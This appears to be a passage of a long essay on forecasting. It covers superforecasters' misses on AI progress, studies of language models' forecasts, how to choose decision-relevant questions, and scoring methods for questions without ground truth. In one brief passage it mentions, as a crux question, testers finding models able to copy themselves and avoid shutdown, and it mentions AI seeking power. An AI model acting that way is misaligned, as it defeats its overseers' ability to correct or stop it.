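The mathematical forecasts were still wrong shortly before the event. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI superforecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. A private foundation had offered $1 million for solving each of these seven famous problems. On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the one on the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*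 (2026) reports that AI had helped to solve several by December.

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" but adds that some experts see no problem. One argument for their view is that many misses can have a single cause. Suppose ten milestones will all be reached if AI progress speeds up, which has a 20 percent chance of happening, and none will be reached otherwise. A forecaster who gives each milestone 20 percent is perfectly calibrated, but there is a one in five chance that all ten will happen. If the milestones were independent, that chance would be about one in ten million. Counting each miss separately therefore makes the forecasters look much worse than they may have been.

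Todd's explanation of his own errors fits this argument. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable, but it turned out to be wrong. Most forecasters did correctly expect that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

The argument gets weaker as the misses continue. Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated AI every year, and a forecaster surprised by an acceleration one year can allow for it the next. Todd says he had corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025, about half a year before the 5 percent forecast, and was more accurate afterwards. The record is a good reason to expect superforecasters to underestimate AI progress in their next forecasts too, though it doesn't prove that they are badly calibrated about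 AI.

The habits that help forecasters win tournaments may be part of the cause. Good forecasters look for similar past cases and expect most things to stay as they are, which works on most tournament questions. But AI has few close precedents, and increases in its test scores can be easy to misread. Todd realised late that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can be as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

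Skill at forecasting AI may not carry over to politics either. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, revisits a scenario for 2026 that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents. But he expected AI propaganda to surge more than it did, and he expected the internet to split into separate ideological camps, which didn't happen. One scenario is weak evidence, but together with the superforecasters' errors it suggests that forecasting skill is partly skill in a particular subject.

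### When more capable models forecast worse

Language models that score higher on standard tests can make worse forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on quantities whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop, such as cases in an epidemic. Rather than answering yes or no, the models gave a range of values for each outcome, including a high one they estimated the outcome had only a 10 percent chance of exceeding.

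Merrill and colleagues scored these ranges with the *continuous ranked probability score*, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. Suppose two forecasters each give a 90 percent chance that an epidemic will cause 1,000 cases in a week. The first gives the remaining 10 percent to 2,000 cases, and the second gives it to a million. The epidemic then causes 1,000 cases. If the question was whether there would be more than 500 cases, both forecasters were certain of the right answer and get a perfect Brier score. On the continuous score, where lower is better, the first gets 10 and the second gets 9,990.

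The researchers then compared the models' accuracy with their general capability, as measured by an index of standard tests. A negative correlation means that the more capable models forecast worse:

| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| House prices in 19 US cities, three years after December 2005 | −0.67 |
| Simulated epidemics that a health measure brings under control | −0.62 |
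| Prices during 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| Late stages of a computer strategy game | −0.42 |
| Measles in US states from 1928 to 1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Influenza in US regions | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Simulated steady growth followed by a fall | +0.61 |

The steady-growth result shows that a sudden fall alone does not cause the problem. More capable models recognised accelerating growth more precisely and projected it further. Their low estimates hardly changed, but their high estimates rose steeply and were far too high when growth stopped. On measles, the more capable models were better two weeks ahead (+0.64) and worse only at longer range.

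Some models forecast that a trend would continue even after noting that it might end. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform could end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the pattern for Covid-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions.

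Greater model size and post-training both seem to make the problem worse. Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on simulated epidemics. Post-training made the error at least ten times larger in 41 percent of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63 percent for the larger one.

The table probably exaggerates how often this would happen. The researchers chose the house prices, hyperinflations and Covid-19 cases because the growth was known to have ended, which penalises forecasts that it would continue. The measles data avoid this bias by including every season before the vaccine, but their result is less certain, with a 95 percent interval from −0.69 to −0.03. The correlations also show only which models did worse, not by how much.

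Yes-or-no scoring hid the failure, which is the most important finding for using forecasts to measure judgment. When the researchers turned the same game forecasts into yes-or-no predictions, the more capable models scored better, with a correlation of +0.50. ForecastBench and similar tests score only yes-or-no predictions, so their scores could improve steadily while forecasts of the worst outcomes got worse.

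Forecasters underestimated AI because they doubted that rapid growth would continue, while these models failed because they relied too heavily on it continuing. Neither assumption works in both cases, so a forecaster has to understand what is driving the growth and what could stop it. Yes-or-no questions about the next few months seldom require that understanding.

More capable models did better at predicting machine learning experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight tasks, such as identifying dog breeds, and asked five models how much each change would raise or lower the program's score. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions were the best, accounting for 49 percent of the variation in the results, and Kimi K3's were the worst, accounting for 13 percent. But accuracy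 varied greatly by task. GPT-6 Astra's predictions accounted for 81 percent of the variation on one task and 2 percent on another, so even within this narrow field, its average accuracy is a poor guide to how far to trust it on a new task.

Bansal and colleagues also conclude that every model underestimated large changes. Any sensible forecaster who cannot predict perfectly would do this, even though it resembles the mistake that people made about AI progress. If luck explains half of the results, the largest changes will usually be partly due to luck, which a good forecast leaves out. Opus 5.5's predictions rose by 0.61 for every increase of 1 in the actual change. Someone using the predictions needs the reverse figure, which is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.8. When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 1, the actual improvement was about 0.8 on average, so its predictions were slightly too large.

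### The treaty forecast and when to distrust

In July 2026 Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to agree to a treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centers were doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1 percent and Preseen's gave 2.2 percent. His movement had recently put much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that he did not give up hope, because he thought the question was outside what these systems are good at, and AI experts had beaten superforecasters on AI before. He admits that this is "a bad look", because he had been predicting that other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters, and he rejected them the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with his own views.

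His reasons have some merit, but they don't apply well to this question. The known forecasting failures are about how fast AI improves, while a treaty depends mostly on what two governments do. Tournaments include many questions about geopolitics, and if Nardo is right, the people who foresaw AI progress are worse at predicting politics. However, a treaty with no close precedent is much less like the usual tournament questions than an election is.

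The known failures could still matter indirectly, because faster progress might frighten governments into negotiating. Suppose a system estimates a 10 percent chance of very fast AI progress, and an 8 percent chance of a treaty with such progress and 0.3 percent without it. Its overall estimate for a treaty is then about 1 percent. If the chance of very fast progress should really be 50 percent, the estimate rises to about 4 percent, which is four times as high but still means a treaty is very unlikely.

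Distrust of a forecast is reasonable when it rests on a record of errors on similar questions, or on a known weakness such as the one Merrill and colleagues found, and when it leads to a specific correction. An unfamiliar question is a reason to be less sure of the answer, but the true chance might be below 1 percent as well as above it. Distrust becomes an excuse when it appears only after an unwelcome answer. If the systems had given the treaty 60 percent, Alexander's movement would probably have quoted them. One safeguard is to decide which questions a system is fit to answer before asking them, and then to accept its answers whether or not they are welcome.

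Alexander could also have accepted the forecast and still defended the spending. Even if a treaty had only a 1 percent chance, spending a lot of money on it could be worthwhile if the treaty mattered enough and the money made it noticeably more likely. To judge that, he would have needed a forecast of how much difference his movement's work would make, but he didn't ask for one.

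## Choosing and framing the questions worth forecasting

A forecasting score would not reflect that Alexander had left out the more useful question. Tournament organisers write the questions, and forecasters get credit only for their answers. An adviser, however, usually has to work out what to ask, and questions that are easier to settle may be less relevant to what a decision-maker wants to know.

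### Precision and relevance

Alexander asked FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. As he points out in Astral Codex Ten, halving could apply to the total number of colds or to the number of people who catch one in a given year. Suppose people catch three colds a year on average and colds occur at random. About 95 people in 100 then catch at least one. If a nasal spray halves everyone's risk, the number of colds halves, but 78 people in 100 still catch at least one. Colds would have to fall by nearly 80 percent to halve the number of people who catch any. The human superforecaster whom Alexander consulted said her answer depended on an ambiguity in the wording.

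A donor may need to know something that neither reading covers. A project that cut colds by 40 percent would fail on the first reading and probably on the second, yet it could be worth far more than it cost. FutureSearch's system suggested two follow-up questions: how likely a 25 percent reduction by 2035 was, and which of the project's approaches (sprays, vaccines or air cleaning) was most likely to make a difference. A donor choosing among those approaches would learn more from the second question than from the original forecast, but no forecasting score would reward the system for this good advice.

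Forecasting organisers try to remove ambiguity from their questions with what *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) calls the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails, but a question about marrying a named person within a year passes. Policymakers want to know how far China will threaten US interests over the coming decades, but nobody can define an interest or a threat precisely enough for forecasters to answer. Forecasters can estimate the chance that a clash with the Chinese navy in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by the end of the year. The death toll and the deadline make this question easy to settle, but it would not count a blockade that killed nobody, which might matter more.

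Even when a question is precise, forecasters sometimes answer a different one. *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) describes a tournament question on whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters with strong political views treated it as a question about whether Israel had killed him, and said no. The best forecasters considered several ways the polonium could have got there and gave a higher probability. The investigators did find evidence of it. Misreading a question in this way lowers a forecaster's tournament score, so the scores measure how well people read questions, but not whether they would have thought to ask them.

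### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is the amount by which an answer improves a decision, on average, if it arrives before the decision-maker has to choose:

value of information = min E[loss(a)] − Σ P(answer) × min E[loss(a) | answer]

Here a is an action, E is an expected value, and "min" means picking the action with the smallest expected loss. The first term is the expected loss from choosing now. The second is the expected loss from choosing after the answer is known, averaged over the possible answers.

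Suppose an official believes a harm has a 10 percent chance of happening. The harm would cost 100, and a precaution that costs 20 would prevent it entirely. The precaution is worth taking when the chance of harm exceeds 20 percent, which is her decision threshold. At 10 percent she does nothing and expects to lose 10.

She could first wait for an indicator that has a 30 percent chance of appearing. If it appears, her belief rises to 24 percent, so she takes the precaution and loses 20. If it doesn't, her belief falls to 4 percent, so she does nothing and expects to lose 4. Her expected loss is

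0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 4 = 8.8

The indicator is worth 10 − 8.8 = 1.2 to her. Knowing for certain whether the harm was coming would be worth 10 − 2 = 8, because she would pay 20 in one case in ten and nothing otherwise.

A second indicator has a one in three chance of appearing. It would move her belief to 12 percent if it appeared and to 9 percent if it didn't. She would do nothing either way, so her expected loss is still 10 and the indicator is worth nothing to her, even if an AI system could forecast it with a perfect Brier score.

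The second indicator might be useful to another official whose precaution cost 11. The threshold would then be 11 percent, and an answer that raised the official's estimate to 12 percent would change the decision. A question's value therefore depends on the asker's options and costs, so a tournament with thousands of readers cannot give each question a single correct value.

### Breaking a large question into small ones

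Forecasters can make a large question forecastable by finding smaller questions that bear on it. Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining forecasting with scenario planning, in which people imagine several very different futures and work out how each could come about. They start from four scenarios for China in 2050 by the research organisation RAND: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. For each scenario, analysts would write a set of short-term questions whose answers would suggest that it was on the way. For a triumphant China, they might ask whether China would control a disputed island by the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023. If the forecasts on many such questions moved in the same direction, the US could reconsider its strategy before any of the events happened.

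Scoblic and Tetlock want the questions in a cluster to be diverse, which helps analysts avoid counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose analysts give a triumphant China a 25 percent chance, and each of three signs is twice as likely in that future as in others. If the signs are independent and all appear, the chance rises to 73 percent. If all three have a single cause, such as one good year for the Chinese economy, they count as only one sign, and the chance rises to 40 percent. Analysts who missed the connection would be far too confident, even if they had forecast the three signs accurately.

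A later method from RAND and Metaculus adds a step for filtering questions. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman break scenarios down into the forces behind them and then into observable signals. They turn the signals into questions and use the value of information to decide which questions to keep.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether a structured method produces more informative questions. They applied it to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, a question nobody can settle soon. In interviews, 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters named events that were reasonably likely and would greatly change their estimate. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the chance of extinction if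 it happened and if it didn't. A *conditional tree* arranges such questions in branches, so that each answer leads to a new estimate and further questions.

The researchers compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. They expressed each question's value as a percentage of the value of knowing for certain whether extinction would happen:

| Question | Where it came from | Share of the maximum value |
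|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or movement | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Researchers succeed in aligning highly capable AI | Platform | 0.28% |
| A computer passes a demanding version of the Turing test | Platform | 0.27% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones from the platforms. The platforms had not been trying to find informative questions, so the comparison mostly shows that popularity is a poor guide to how informative a question is. The method also took a lot of work, with more than 20 long interviews, and the ratings came from only eight people making quick judgments about very small probabilities.

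Unlike the formula above, McCaslin and colleagues' measure depends on how much an answer is expected to change a belief, whether or not it would change a decision. The official's second indicator would move her belief by a little over one percentage point on average, so it would get some credit on such a measure. Measuring changes in belief makes sense when researchers don't know who will use the answers, but a question can rank highly without helping anyone decide.

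### A disagreement that few questions could narrow

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven domain experts who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and asked them to find questions that would bring their views closer. Over eight weeks they read, argued and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of these questions would resolve by 2030.

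The discussion hardly narrowed the disagreement between the two groups. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The gap between a typical pair was 22.7 percentage points, and the participants' forecasts implied that one of the best cruxes would narrow that gap by about 1.2 points by 2030.

The institute suggests that this is partly to be expected, because if one short-term question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The two sides also wanted to know different things. The worried group's best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could get AI to pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power in harmful ways. One question that mattered to both was whether METR, a group that tests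 AI models, or a similar group would find that models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress are often discussed but were weak cruxes, so an AI system that forecast them very accurately would do little to settle the argument about risk.

Reframing the main question had a much larger effect. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included harms such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the worried group's median was 40 percent and the sceptics' was 30. The agreement is real, but the question is so broad that it hides a dispute about timing. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Someone deciding what to do this decade would need the narrower question, on which the two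 groups still disagreed widely.

### What AI systems can do

AI can already do much of the work of writing precise questions. Bosse and colleagues produced their 1,499 questions by giving AI agents 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, and having them propose up to seven rough questions for each. Other agents added exact rules for resolving the questions and checked the finished versions. A question was kept only if the checkers rated it "great" for both quality and clarity and were very sure that an AI agent could resolve it.

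The surviving questions were mostly well formed. An expert checked a sample of 100 by hand, and from it Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 3.9 percent had to be annulled, compared with about 8 percent on Metaculus, where people write the questions. The AI system that looked up the answers got an estimated 4.9 percent wrong. Both estimates are rough because they depend on three and four cases.

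Experts who looked at 149 of the questions called 16.8 percent trivial or otherwise uninteresting. Bosse and colleagues list being "decision-relevant" only as a secondary quality, since it depends on who is deciding. One of their questions was whether coal would supply at least 16 percent of US electricity in October 2025. The answer could matter to a coal company, but nobody checked whether it would change what any particular person did. Many other questions asked whether a large institution would do within three months what it had said it would do. The answer was almost always no, so a forecaster could do well on these just by knowing that large institutions are slow.

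One of the study's experiments comes closer to scoring the choice of question by its results. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five sub-questions that might help answer the main one, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it was given this material. The improvement may have come from well-chosen sub-questions, but it may also have come from the extra research, some of which was two days more recent. A fairer test would compare these sub-questions with carelessly chosen ones that received the same amount of research.

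Researchers face a similar choice when they decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI system wrote the code in every run. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same limits, and their best attempt was the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it typically needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score.

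TasteVal therefore scores a kind of question choice by results, since each experiment is a question and a badly chosen one wastes computing time. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the research problems in advance, and they say they did not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. The models also usually did not have to decide what success meant. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, but it suggests that a good part of the models' success depends on having a clear target.

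To test how well models choose research problems, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked them which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, while another researcher would agree on an estimated 77 percent. The test included only pairs on which the original raters felt strongly and the proposals' scores differed clearly. Before the raters discussed their views and the weaker preferences were dropped, they agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time, so on most choices between proposals there may be no human consensus to score a model against.

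### Whether choosing a question is a prediction

People who equate judgment with prediction can argue that choosing a question is itself a prediction about which answers will matter. A participant in a discussion Linch started disagreed, saying that deciding where to apply one's forecasting skill isn't a forecasting problem.

The reply is partly right. To choose between the two indicators, the official has to estimate how likely each is to appear and how much it would change her belief. She can later see whether the indicators appeared, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, once their questions start to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as they had expected to. People can also be wrong about what matters. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an analysis of nearly two million US diplomatic cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats often misjudged which events of their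 time would prove historically important.

If choosing questions were only a matter of forecasting, good forecasters should also choose well. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested both abilities in the same AI models. Six models read seven recent papers on language technology and proposed five small experiments for each paper. They set a threshold for each experiment's result, estimated the probability that the result would pass it, and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were. Other AI systems ran all the experiments, and three models judged their value.

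The models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from forecasting the base rate. The models did less well at choosing which experiments to run. In 38 percent of cases, their first choice was the experiment that the judges valued most, compared with 20 percent for a random pick, but taking the experiment that the model had written down first worked about as well. The models also favoured experiments that were likely to pass, and 47 percent of their first choices did, compared with 29 percent of their last choices. A high chance of passing is a poor reason to run an experiment, because people learn little from a result that everyone expects.

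Kanke's results don't refute the reply. The models forecast whether a result would pass a threshold rather than whether it would be valuable, and better forecasts of value might have led them to choose better experiments. The judges were also AI models, and they saw the results before rating the experiments. Still, the results did not show that models with good forecasting scores could also choose experiments well.

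The reply is weaker when the whole framing is wrong. Scoblic and Tetlock recount RAND's first attempt to model a nuclear strategy, after the Second World War. The model produced a plan to overwhelm Soviet air defenses with a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers that carried no bombs, because the US had too little nuclear material to arm them. It gave no weight to the pilots' lives. The plan would have been absurd even if every forecast behind it, such as how many planes the Soviets could shoot down, had been perfectly calibrated.

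Better forecasters might have predicted that the Air Force would reject the plan, but somebody would first have had to think of asking. To answer well, that person would also have had to notice that the model left out the pilots, and anyone who noticed that could have corrected the model without a forecast. The value-of-information formula has the same limit, because it takes the possible actions, their losses and the candidate questions as given. Prediction can rank those questions, but it doesn't supply a missing one or establish that pilots' deaths count as a loss.

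Decision-makers have a reason to help choose the questions, even if AI becomes very good at suggesting them. Harford argues that much of the value of forecasting lies in the process. A good scenario exercise makes experts and decision-makers think about the future together. Someone who only requests a forecast misses that, just as someone who has a language model write an essay misses the thinking that goes into drafting it. The evidence for this is limited. Harford cites research by Tetlock and others finding that forecasting tournaments tend to reduce participants' political polarisation, but that research concerns answering questions, not choosing them. Scoblic and Tetlock report that forecasters complain of a lack of consistent evidence for the benefits of scenario planning. Still, a modest version of the exercise takes little effort. Before asking an AI system for forecasts, an official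 can write down her options and what she would do after each possible answer, then drop any question whose answer wouldn't change what she does.

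## Questions that never resolve or resolve too late

Many of the answers that would change an official's decision can't be checked until after she acts, and some can never be checked. There are four common reasons for this.

- *The answer comes too late.* Whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 has a definite answer, but today's governments have to set their policies long before then.
- *The answer concerns a path nobody took.* The US did not impose a national mask mandate in August 2020, so no death count shows how many lives one would have saved.
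- *People dispute the terms.* Two people can watch the same video and disagree about whether it is misinformation because they mean different things by the word.
- *Nobody agrees on a test.* People who agree on every fact about North Korea may still disagree about whether a lower risk of war justifies sanctions that impoverish ordinary people.

Sometimes the event being forecast would make the forecaster's reward worthless. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a consultant who estimates the chance that a firm will go bankrupt this quarter and is paid by the firm afterwards. She gets nothing if the firm fails, so she has a strong incentive to say that the chance is zero.

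Questions are easier to handle when the only obstacle to answering them is expense. If researchers can afford to repeat only one of ten experiments, they can collect forecasts for all ten and then choose one at random to repeat. Each forecast has a one in ten chance of receiving a proper score, so the expected reward is a tenth as large, but forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe.

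When no outcome is available, the tester has to use a substitute. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for doing this and could not yet recommend them for science, policy or business, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak.

### Predicting another group's forecast

*Reciprocal scoring* judges forecasts against those of another skilled group instead of the actual outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reciprocal Scoring* that people with strong forecasting records be split into separate teams, with each person predicting the other team's median forecast and earning more for a closer prediction. If a forecaster expects the other team to be careful and unbiased, her best guess of their median is also her best guess of the truth. Alexander explains in *Mantic Monday 11/15* that the most accurate answer is then the natural one for everyone to converge on.

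Forecasters could also converge on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say 0, or all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. If they win the prize only when all three answers match, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. The lazy answers stop being stable if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling. Lehmann describes an experiment with a related method in which players quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while players paid a flat fee were more honest.

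Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using information that others lack. Someone who has read an important article in a little-known language can expect a better score by ignoring it if she thinks the other team has missed it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams seldom miss much. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that nobody finds it is about 0.5 percent. But one person's discovery moves the team's median only if she convinces many of her teammates.

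To test the method, they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases, whose values became known within a month. They told one group that its forecasts would be scored against the outcomes, another that its forecasts would be scored against those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that its forecasts would not be scored. On a standardised scale of error, where lower is better, the groups' medians were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. A second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, slightly favoured scoring against outcomes. This is good evidence that people try harder when they will be compared with experts. But Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting people they had reason to trust more than themselves, and they might behave differently when predicting their equals.

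In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how many American lives 13 Covid policies would save that year. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total Covid deaths without any new policy, which could later be compared with the official count. Their pooled median was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021, but the US reported nearly 379,000 deaths in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The teams' agreement about the policies did not reveal that their baseline was too low. The ranking may still be right, but forecasters who expect too few deaths will probably also underestimate how many a policy could prevent.

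A shared error can pass a test of agreement. Suppose an event has a 40 percent chance of happening, but a mistake in a widely read report makes it look much less likely. The median forecast is 10 percent on one team and 12 percent on the other. Dana, on the first team, notices the mistake and says 40 percent, while her teammate Eric says 10.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Squared distance from the other team's median | Expected Brier score |
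|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 40% | 0.0784 | 0.24 |
| Eric | 10% | 0.0004 | 0.33 |

Lower scores are better in both columns. Dana would score better on average against actual outcomes, but reciprocal scoring gives her a penalty 196 times as large as Eric's. Adding forecasters who have read the same report would not help. Two runs of the same language model might agree even more closely than these teams, because the runs share training as well as sources.

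### Rewarding the surprisingly common answer

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, tries to avoid rewarding people for following the majority. Each person gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Her answer then earns

score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, use the example of asking people whether they have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. Suppose 40 percent say yes, but the group had predicted 30 percent. "Yes" scores 0.29 and "no" scores −0.15, although "no" was the more common answer.

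The method relies on people treating their own answer as evidence about others. Someone who has exaggerated her deductions will tend to think the practice is more common than other people think it is, so she expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. Someone who has never exaggerated expects the same of "no", so both expect to earn most by telling the truth.

Weaver and Prelec showed 133 people 72 names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which they recognised. People who earned bonuses through the truth serum claimed to know fewer of the invented ones than a control group, even when they also received ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise. But the researchers had told them that honesty would pay, and Lehmann argues that most such studies test whether people believe this statement, not whether the formula works. Better evidence comes from a version in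 which participants received no explanation and saw only their scores, yet claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on.

Honest answers can still be wrong, so *Surprising Popularity* describes a further step, treating the answer that is more common than the group predicted as more likely to be true. Suppose 60 percent of a group think that Sydney is the capital of Australia and expect only 10 percent to say Canberra. The other 40 percent know that it is Canberra but expect only 30 percent to say so. The average prediction for Canberra is 18 percent and the actual share is 40 percent, so the method correctly picks Canberra even though most of the group said Sydney.

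The surprisingly popular method, which picks the answer that more people give than predicted, can pick a delusion. Suppose 2 percent of people believe that the Earth is flat and expect 10 percent to agree, while everyone else expects 1 percent. The average prediction is about 1.2 percent, which is less than the actual 2 percent, so the method picks the flat Earth. The method works when a minority knows something that the majority doesn't, but no one can tell from the answers alone whether it does.

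### Letting the last forecast, or a later judge, decide

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last forecast in a market as a substitute for the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast there is a small chance that the market closes. If the last forecast is r, someone who moved the market from a to b earns

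r × ln(b/a) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))

A forecaster who raises the market's forecast from 50 to 70 percent earns 0.17 if the last forecast is 80 percent and loses 0.17 if it is 40 percent. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead.

The last forecaster's report is a reasonable substitute for the truth because she has seen every earlier report. But an early forecaster might profit by misleading her. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of someone who believes 49 percent but reports 99, as if she had strong private evidence. If the next person knows little and trusts her, the market stays near 99 and she earns more than she would by being honest. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium if enough later forecasters bring independent information, because that information outweighs the false report. Forecasters earn nothing if they all repeat the same number.

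The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs, reasons perfectly, and has evidence that is independent of everyone else's, conditional on the true answer. The mistaken report in Dana's example would violate the last assumption. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls the design promising but raises the concern that it gives the last trader great power and assumes that traders don't care about the outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves consider experiments the most important next step. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market in which traders can also submit evidence, so the record contains reasons as well as prices. Someone then has to check the evidence, and if the traders do it, the usual guarantees of honesty don't apply straightforwardly.

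A tester could also score an AI's predictions against the verdict of judges who will know more later. Ozzie Gooen, who builds tools for forecasting and decision analysis, suggests in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025) that AI systems predict how particular experts would answer a strategic question after deliberating. The tester could convene the experts for only a small random sample of the questions, so the cost need not be high. This works well for questions with disputed terms such as "misinformation", because the experts' ruling settles what the term means for the test.

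The judges could use later research to assess options that were not chosen. Karger and colleagues did this informally for their pandemic teams. The teams had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people as the second least effective policy, and a later study of 114 European regions also found bans on large gatherings among the least effective measures. But the teams had ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that the order their teams considered was stricter than most real ones. A judge would have to decide whether that difference adequately explains the conflicting evidence. A judge who had learned from the same mistaken sources as the forecasters would also reward their mistakes.

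### Checking forecasts against each other

Testers can check whether forecasts are logically consistent without knowing the outcome. Suppose an AI system gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least five. Any win by at least five points is also a win by at least one, so at least one of the forecasts must be wrong.

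In 2024, Paleka and colleagues proposed using such checks to evaluate AI forecasters and found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. But consistency is easy to achieve without knowledge. A system that always gives an event and its opposite 50 percent each passes the most basic check.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of making a GPT-5.1 forecaster more consistent on ForecastBench questions. For each question they generated related ones, such as its opposite or a stricter version. For their own method, they trained a smaller model on questions with known outcomes. This model read the forecaster's reasoning on each question and its related ones, then revised the probabilities.

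| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations like the election example |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −82.5% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53.5% |
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% |

A lower Brier score is better, so the untrained model produced perfectly consistent forecasts that were less accurate than the originals. In the election example, the smallest change that removes the contradiction is to set both forecasts to 45 percent. This improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50 and 40 percent, but if they are 40 and 30 percent, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it less accurate.

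When Yuan and colleagues withheld the forecaster's reasoning from their trained model, the improvement shrank from 9.3 to 2.7 percent. Most of the gain seems to have come from comparing evidence across questions, which the model learned to do from outcomes. Testers can find mistakes in forecasts about 2100 by looking for inconsistencies, but perfect consistency would be little reason to trust the forecasts.

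### Records that cover decades

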